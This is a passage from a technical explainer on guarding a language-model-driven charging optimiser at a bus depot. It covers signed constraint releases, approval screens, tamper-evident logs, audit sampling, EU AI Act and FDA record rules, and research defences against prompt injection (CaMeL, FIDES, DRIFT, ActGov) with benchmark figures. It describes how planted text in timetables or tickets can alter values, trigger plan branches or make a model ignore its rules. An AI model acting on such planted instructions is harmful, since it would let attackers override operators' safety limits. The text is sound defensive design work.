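No program that handles requests, including the solver, holds a private key. An intruder who controlled the whole pipeline could write a new constraint file, but an intact solver would not load it. If the intruder had also altered the solver, the gate would still check plans against the approved limits, provided the gate runs on a separate computer.

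The solver can accept a prepared emergency limit with only the operator's signature, after running the containment test itself. It must also check that no old constraint is missing, because the containment test would still pass if a redundant one such as D were lost.

A superseded version with looser limits still carries two valid signatures, so the solver could accept it again. The solver should therefore accept only a version number higher than the one in force.

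Anyone who can replace the public keys can approve any change. Changing the list of keys therefore needs at least the same signatures as loosening a constraint, and the solver should read the list from a place its own account can't alter.

### The approval screen

A signature proves who approved a file, but not that they understood it. If a language model summarises the change, the summary can be accurate and still mislead. For the engineer's formula 2x + y ≤ 1300, the model might write "counts fast charging double because it heats the transformer more". That is her real reason, but the summary leaves out the 950 kW load.

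Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the old and new versions:

| Line on the screen | Content | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change | x + y ≤ 800 becomes 2x + y ≤ 1300 | Comparison of the two files |
| Type | Loosening | Containment test |
| Worst new plan | 950 kW on TX1, 150 kW above the old limit | Largest x + y in the new set |
| Next plan with the usual objective | x = 350, y = 600, worth 2250 instead of 2100 | Solver |
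| Hazard | Overheated insulation, then fire or loss of supply | A's record in the old version |
| Hash | A short code, also shown on the signing device | Calculated from the release |

The old record is a hazard because the same proposal might have rewritten it. The approver compares the hash with the one on her signing device to make sure she is signing the release shown on the screen.

Names and comments can also contain persuasive text. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), software replaces each piece of text on a web page with its length before a model receives the page's structure and proposes rules for reading the page. The approval screen can likewise show "comment, 212 characters" in place of a comment until the approver has entered her own figure for the transformer.

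Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, propose a similar restriction for a language model that judges changes to an agent's plan or rules. The model would receive a structured record of the proposed change, but none of the web pages or e-mails that led to it. They want a model because some changes have to be judged by their meaning. A simple program can't tell, for instance, whether a replacement web address suits the agent's task. The depot rarely needs such a judge, because the containment test gives an exact answer for linear limits. A model could still flag a missing inspection report, but its output shouldn't count as a signature.

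### CaMeL and FIDES

Agent designers have tried to separate instructions from data inside the pipeline. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) does this with two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as an e-mail address. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, ordinary code checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

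At the depot, the privileged model would read the manager's request and write a plan to look up tomorrow's timetable, extract the power the buses need, and call the solver. The quarantined model would read the timetable and return, say, 450 and 400 kW. A sentence planted in the timetable could change those two numbers but could not add a step to the plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, notes that untrusted data can still determine which existing branch of a plan runs, though it can't create new branches. For the depot, this is a reason to keep limits out of branches. If a plan includes "if the timetable is full, start the prepared override", anyone who can edit the timetable can trigger the override.

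*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which is more flexible. It stores an untrusted result in a variable when adding it to the conversation would lower the planner's trust level. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the agent may choose to inspect the variable, but then loses access to some later actions. This puts the low-water mark into practice. A depot agent could read a whole ticket when it needs to, but could not then take any action reserved for trusted processes.

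*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports such labels with a formal argument that changing untrusted input cannot change any value that passes a test for being trusted. The depot can test this in practice by running the pipeline twice with the same request but completely different tickets, then comparing the hashes of the constraint set and the quantity map. If either hash differs, ticket text has affected the constraints or quantities. Matching hashes don't prove that it never could, but the test takes little enough compute to run every night.

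CaMeL checks a tool call only when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their software translates the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path through them for one that breaks a rule, such as isolating a computer without approval. It returns any such path so that the model can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. A depot could use it to reject any plan that includes a step that changes limits.

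### Fixed or adaptable rules

Fixing a plan or its rules in advance protects them from later text but may leave the agent unable to finish its work. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to plot last week's sales. The web address in its plan has closed and been replaced, so an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call.

A fixed rule can also be too strict and too loose at once. Roughly, CaMeL's rule for one benchmark allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user's request. This stops a user from paying a bill whose details are in an attached invoice. But the rule doesn't check where the amount came from, so if the user names the recipient and the agent looks up the price online, a planted figure can raise the payment. Xiang and colleagues conclude that an agent's plan and rules often have to change during a task, and that the main problem is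 telling good updates from malicious ones. They accept that a complete formal guarantee is impossible if a model does this.

In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one model lists the tool calls the task should need, and the conditions their arguments must meet, before the agent reads any outside text. If the agent later makes a call that departs from this list, the system permits it if it only reads data. If the call changes data or contacts third parties, a second model judges whether it fits the user's request, and either adds it to the list or asks the user. A third component checks everything the tools return and removes instructions that conflict with the user's request.

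They added these parts one at a time, using GPT-4o mini on the AgentDojo benchmark:

| Setting | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed rules | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Rules that adapt | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Rules that adapt, with planted instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Fixed rules hurt performance most on tasks that needed three or more tool calls. Letting the rules adapt recovered most of the tasks lost under fixed rules, but more than doubled the share of attacks that succeeded. Removing planted instructions then brought that share below the level for fixed rules. When Li and colleagues designed attacks to get past the component that removes these instructions, the success rate rose only to about 2%.

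The defence has worked less well with newer models. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, tested DRIFT and several other systems against their own. These are their results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent:

| Defence | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
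| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 3.9% | 79.6% | 6.3% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0% |

AgentDyn consists of open-ended tasks, some of which require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. CaMeL completed none of them, which supports the case against fixed plans. But on AgentDojo, as many attacks succeeded with DRIFT as with no defence. A model that judges updates can evidently fail even when it sees little outside text.

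ActGov falls between the two sides. A language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of normal work and records of past attacks. A logic solver then searches for cases where the rules would allow a forbidden action. If it finds none, administrators review the rules and the system freezes them. During a task, a model still reads untrusted text, but only to fill in a form with fixed choices, such as whether a tool argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary code then applies the frozen rules to the completed form.

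The process resembles the depot's change control. In Biba's terms, the drafting model has dropped to a low integrity level by reading records of attacks, and the solver and the administrators decide whether its draft may become trusted. Under the drafting instructions, evidence from attacks may also be used only to restrict what an agent can do.

Zhang and colleagues developed ActGov's rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half, which gave ActGov an advantage over the other systems. When they used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of the tasks that contained no attack. A depot with frozen rules could have the same problem when it starts a new task. The rules would keep the equipment safe, but they might block so much work that managers would demand a quick change.

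Commercial products mostly use fixed rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined public documentation for 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fourteen let people write rules in some form, and none rewrote its rules during a task. But 5 of the 14 policy layers the paper classified relied on the model to follow written instructions. A planted sentence can't alter such a rule, but it can cause the model to ignore it, which has the same effect. None of the products let users label data as trusted or untrusted, as FIDES requires, so the evidence for labelling still comes from research prototypes.

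### Fixed outer limits and adaptable inner ones

In an optimiser, the two sides' approaches can apply to different layers, which resolves much of this dispute. The constraint set stays fixed during a task, while the model may rewrite the task constraints any number of times. The solver still searches only within F, the plans that satisfy the constraint set, so even an attacker who controlled every rewrite could not get a plan outside F.

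The depot can therefore let the inner layer adapt freely. If a timetable changes at midnight, the model can raise the minimum for fast charging from 400 to 450 kW without anyone's approval. If a planted sentence leads the model to raise it to 5000 kW, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, and the transformer stays safe. ActGov's global rules and Progent's generic policies serve as the same kind of outer layer. The tests of ActGov and Progent did not measure how much protection this layer gave by itself, so the argument for it depends on the mathematics and on correct software.

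This arrangement leaves two problems. First, an attacker can still cause harm inside F, for example by persuading the model to leave ten particular buses uncharged. Defences such as DRIFT and FIDES are useful here, because an occasional failure delays some buses rather than damaging a transformer. Second, a legitimate task may need a plan outside F. The software can't adapt, so someone has to request an override or a new release.

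How much work it is to sign a release for each change depends on how often changes are needed. Xiang and colleagues limit their argument to general-purpose agents and exclude those with predefined workflows. A coding agent may need access to new files every few minutes, which is too often for someone to sign a release each time. A depot does much the same work every night, and its electrical transformer doesn't change during a task, so it should need few releases.

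### Approvers also read untrusted text

The rule seems too strict to apply to people, because the owner and the independent approver also read e-mails, tickets and inspection reports. If their trust level dropped to that of everything they had read, nobody could change a constraint. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agent memory, acknowledges a related gap in its guarantees. What a system displays can influence what a user types next, and the system then trusts that input.

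The objection is right that approval by a person is an exception to Biba's rules and has no mathematical guarantee. But the depot needs some way to change its limits, and people have advantages over the model. The model reads outside text every hour, so an attacker has thousands of chances a year to influence it. The approvers decide whether to loosen a limit only a few times a year and can take a day over each decision. They can also check a claim away from the screen, by reading the rating plate or telephoning the inspector.

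Two approvers help only if the same document can't mislead both. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* recommends using parties that are independent by construction, such as people who use separate authenticated channels or belong to different organisations. At the depot, if a forged inspection report lists the transformer's capacity as 950 kW and both engineers work from the same copy, the second signature adds little protection. The owner should get the report from the inspector, and the approver should get the transformer's rating directly from the manufacturer.

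The depot should also plan for both signers being deceived. The reference set with x + y ≤ 950, built into the gate, limits the damage if both sign by mistake. The gate's software should have no command for raising that limit, so that someone has to visit the site with a new file to change it. The 24-hour wait before a loosened constraint takes effect gives everyone named in A's record a chance to object, including people who never saw the forged report.

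## Keeping and auditing the record of changes

If a forged report deceives both signers, somebody will later have to find out which plans used the bad limit, so the depot should keep two linked logs. The change log records every change to the constraint set or the quantity map, and the decision log records every run of the solver. Ordinary code writes both, because a planted sentence could cause a language model to leave something out.

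### One entry of each kind

The override after the road closure could produce this entry, with invented times and numbers:

| Field | Log of changes, entry 212 |
| --- | --- |
| Proposer | Night operator, Saturday 14 November 2026, 20:40 |
| Change | TX1-LOAD from 800 to 850 kW |
| Old and new version | 6.2.0 and 7.0.0, with the hash of each |
| Test result | Loosening; the largest newly permitted load on TX1 is 850 kW |
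| Reason | Road closure; 14 buses returned three hours late |
| Evidence | Hash of the manufacturer's overload table |
| Approvers | Head of electrical safety, 21:05; independent approver, 21:30; both signatures |
| Start and expiry | Saturday 22:00 to Sunday 04:00 |

At 04:00 the software restores the 800 kW limit and adds an entry for version 7.1.0. In the meantime, the solver makes a plan for each hour:

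| Field | Log of decisions, plan for Sunday 01:00 to 02:00 |
| --- | --- |
| Text the model read | Hashes of the manager's request and the timetable |
| Extracted objective | Maximise 3x + 2y |
| Task constraints | x ≥ 450 and y ≥ 400 |
| Version in force | 7.0.0, with the hashes of the constraint set, quantity map and solver |
| Override | Change entry 212 |
| Result | Optimal: x = 450, y = 400, value 2150 |
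| Binding constraints | TX1-LOAD and both task constraints |
| Shadow price of TX1-LOAD | 3 pence an hour per kilowatt |
| Gate | Passed, using version 7.0.0 |

The shadow price is 3 pence instead of the usual 2 because one more kilowatt could go to a fast charger.

The change entry's number connects the two logs. An auditor who finds an 850 kW plan can look up who permitted it. If the overload table turns out to be forged, she can use entry 212 to find all six hourly plans that relied on the table.

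The logs also need entries for refused requests and infeasible runs. Without them, nobody would notice if one approver refused a request on Monday and her deputy accepted it on Friday. The software corrects a mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the old one unchanged.

The requests belong in a separate store, with only their hashes in the log. The depot can then delete a request that contains personal details without damaging the log, and an auditor can search the log with a language model without exposing the model to instructions planted in the requests.

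### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Someone who wants to hide an overload might edit the log afterwards. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next. If eₙ is entry n and H is the hash function, then

cₙ = H(eₙ, cₙ₋₁)

Changing 850 to 800 in entry 212 changes c₂₁₂ and every later hash. An intruder who controls the log's computer could recalculate them all, so the depot has to send the latest hash somewhere its own staff can't alter it. If it sends the hash to headquarters every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour's entries without creating a mismatch with headquarters' copy.

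To check one old entry against the latest hash, an auditor has to recalculate the chain from that entry onwards. This is quick for a single depot, which makes 8,760 hourly plans a year. A company with 114 depots makes about a million. A regulator investigating one night shouldn't need all those plans, and the company may not want to hand them over.

A *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, gives a much shorter proof. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄:

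a = H(h₁, h₂)  b = H(h₃, h₄)  root = H(a, b)

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the company supplies the entry, h₄ and a. The regulator calculates h₃ from the entry, then b, then the root, and compares the result with the root that the company published at the time. The proof needs one extra hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes are enough for a log of a million entries. With SHA-256 they take 640 bytes. A similar short proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

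Neither method proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the manufacturer never permitted 850 kW, the chain preserves a false entry. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, such as a driver charging a bus by hand.

A valid signature also does not show that the approver read anything. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. The argument concerns high-risk AI systems in general, but it applies well to the depot's approvals. The log of changes could record whether the approver opened the inspection report, and what figure she entered for the transformer before she saw the proposal. A careless approver could still open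 the report without reading it and copy a colleague's figure.

### The auditor's work

The auditor should be someone who neither proposes nor approves constraints at the depot. She has four jobs.

**Reconstructing the set in force.** To find the constraints for Sunday 15 November at 01:00, she finds the last release that took effect before then, which is 7.0.0, fetches its files and recalculates their hashes. She must go by the time a release took effect, not when the approvers signed it. If a limit depends on the temperature, she also needs the reading stored with the plan. The computers' clocks must agree, because a gate whose clock is five minutes fast will seem to have let the override run past 04:00.

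To rerun a decision, an auditor gives the logged objective, task constraints and files to the same solver release, which should return x = 450, y = 400 again. A different plan suggests that the log is missing an input or that the solver used other files. If that release no longer runs, the auditor can check that the old plan satisfies the constraints and that no other plan satisfying them has a higher objective value.

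The auditor reads the manager's request and judges whether "maximise 3x + 2y" was a fair translation. She doesn't rerun the language model, since it may extract something different the second time or no longer be available. She can also run the same problem under version 6.2.0. The solver reports that it is infeasible, which confirms that the buses' stated needs could not be met within 800 kW. She would have to check the timetable to find out whether the buses really needed that much.

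**Matching loosenings to approvals.** The auditor runs the containment test on each pair of successive versions herself, because a fault in the release software could have mislabelled a loosening as a change of wording. Every loosening should have two valid signatures from people who held the right roles at the time and had not proposed the change. A program can run these checks on the whole log.

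**Comparing what was enforced with what was approved.** The approved version may never have reached the equipment, as happened with the hospital pumps that kept using old drug libraries. The auditor compares the approved hashes with those the solver and the gate recorded on each run, then checks the meter on TX1. If it still shows 850 kW at 04:30 on Sunday, the equipment is still running under the override, even though the log records that the override ended.

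### How many overrides to check

A program can verify signatures, but a person has to find out whether an approval was real, by asking the signer about it and tracing the evidence to its source. A company with many depots may have too many overrides to check each one this way, so the auditor takes a random sample.

Suppose 5% of overrides lack a genuine approval. Each one she picks has a 95% chance of being sound, so the probability that a sample of 60 contains at least one bad one is

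1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

or about 95%. The number she needs rises quickly as the fault becomes rarer:

| Share of overrides without approval | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a sample of 60 overrides contains no bad ones, that is fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% of all overrides are bad, but weak evidence that fewer than 1% are. If 1% were bad, a sample of that size would include a bad one only 45% of the time.

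The formula assumes a large number of overrides. If the company granted only 200 and 10 of them lacked approval, a sample of 60 would have a 97% chance of including at least one of the 10. A single depot with a dozen overrides a year should check them all.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad approval in the sample. If she misses one in five, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 1 − 0.96⁶⁰, or 91%. The sample must also be random, so the formula does not apply if the depot manager picks the files or the auditor takes the 60 most recent.

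Sampling the log cannot reveal overrides that are missing from it. To look for those, the auditor should start from the meter readings, pick random hours in which TX1 carried more than 800 kW, and check the log for an override that covers each one.

### Signs of trouble between audits

Software can calculate a few figures from the logs every month, so that problems don't have to wait for the auditor:

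| Figure | What it may point to | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of loosenings to tightenings | Steady pressure on the limits | One large loosening, which counts the same as a small one |
| Time from request to approval | Approval without reading, if it takes a minute; likely workarounds, if it takes a week | An approver who waits a day and then signs unread |
| Expired overrides still active | A site that did not restore the old limit | Overrides that the depot renews on time, again and again |
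| Overdue reviews | Limits that nobody is checking | Reviews completed on time by changing only the date |
| Share of loosening requests refused | An approver who never says no | Requests that a colleague discouraged informally |
| Hours with charging but no decision entry | Charging outside the optimiser | Extra charging during an hour that does have an entry |

Two of these figures should always be zero: expired overrides still active and hours without an entry. A single case of either deserves an investigation the same day. The other figures take longer to interpret. A depot that loosens its constraints three times a year can go from a ratio of 1 to a ratio of 3 by chance, or because it bought a larger transformer.

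Managers could also improve the ratio without making anything safer. Lowering C from 600 to 599, then to 598, counts as two tightenings but has almost no effect, so the company should not pay bonuses on these figures. The year-on-year change in the largest load that the constraints permit on each piece of equipment is harder to manipulate. If small changes have raised the total on TX1 from 800 to 900 kW, this measure shows the full 100 kW increase, however many tightenings the depot made elsewhere.

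### Logging under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields to log only for some biometric systems. According to aai-institute's *Record keeping*, companies have to work out what to log from their own risk assessment and the system's purpose. The two depot logs would cover much of this.

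Article 19 of the act requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use the system. Six months is too short for the depot because damage to insulation may take years to appear, so the depot should keep the log of changes for as long as the transformer is in service. The log of decisions also takes little storage, since a year of hourly entries at 2 kilobytes each takes up about 18 megabytes. The software vendor Flux Point Studios points out that a system often stays in use after the contract with the supplier that stores its logs has ended, so the depot needs its own copies.

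These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, a few days before many of them were due to start, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

| System | Date |
| --- | --- |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including parts of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
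| AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Those intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company may also need the log of changes to show when it altered a system's design (see the third row). Whether raising one limit counts as a significant change will probably depend on the case.

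The depot's optimiser may well fall outside the high-risk class. Annex III covers, among other things, safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. According to the regulation's introduction, systems meant only to optimise performance have no safety function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* similarly excludes a system that forecasts demand to optimise a grid, because other equipment handles the core safety functions, but includes one that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns.

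The Commission's draft guidelines also require the user to be an officially designated "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Few bus depots are likely to qualify, though a grid company might. The Commission was consulting on the draft until 23 June 2026.

The gate has a safety purpose, but it may not count as AI. The act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The gate only adds up kilowatts and compares the total with 800. A depot without a separate gate would have a weaker case for staying outside the class, because a fault in its optimiser could damage the transformer directly.

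### Electronic records under 21 CFR Part 11

The United States has more detailed rules for companies that the FDA regulates, such as drug manufacturers. They could apply to a drug factory that used a similar optimiser to run its production lines, but not to a bus depot. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* gives the text in force in June 2026. Software must keep an audit trail that records the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. The company must keep this trail at least as long as the record, and a change must not obscure what the record contained before. Only authorised people may sign or alter records. The company must also keep an audit trail of revisions to the system's documentation, in the order they happened.

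These rules closely match the depot's change log, including the practice of correcting an entry by adding a new one. They don't require hash chains or a test of whether a change loosens a constraint, so a factory could comply and still not notice that a change had raised a limit.

The FDA also enforces the Part 11 rules less strictly than their text suggests. In its guidance *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, the agency takes a narrow view of which records the rules cover. It does not intend to act against companies over certain requirements, including those for audit trails and record retention, while it re-examines the rules. Companies must still keep any records that the underlying laws on drugs, devices or food require.
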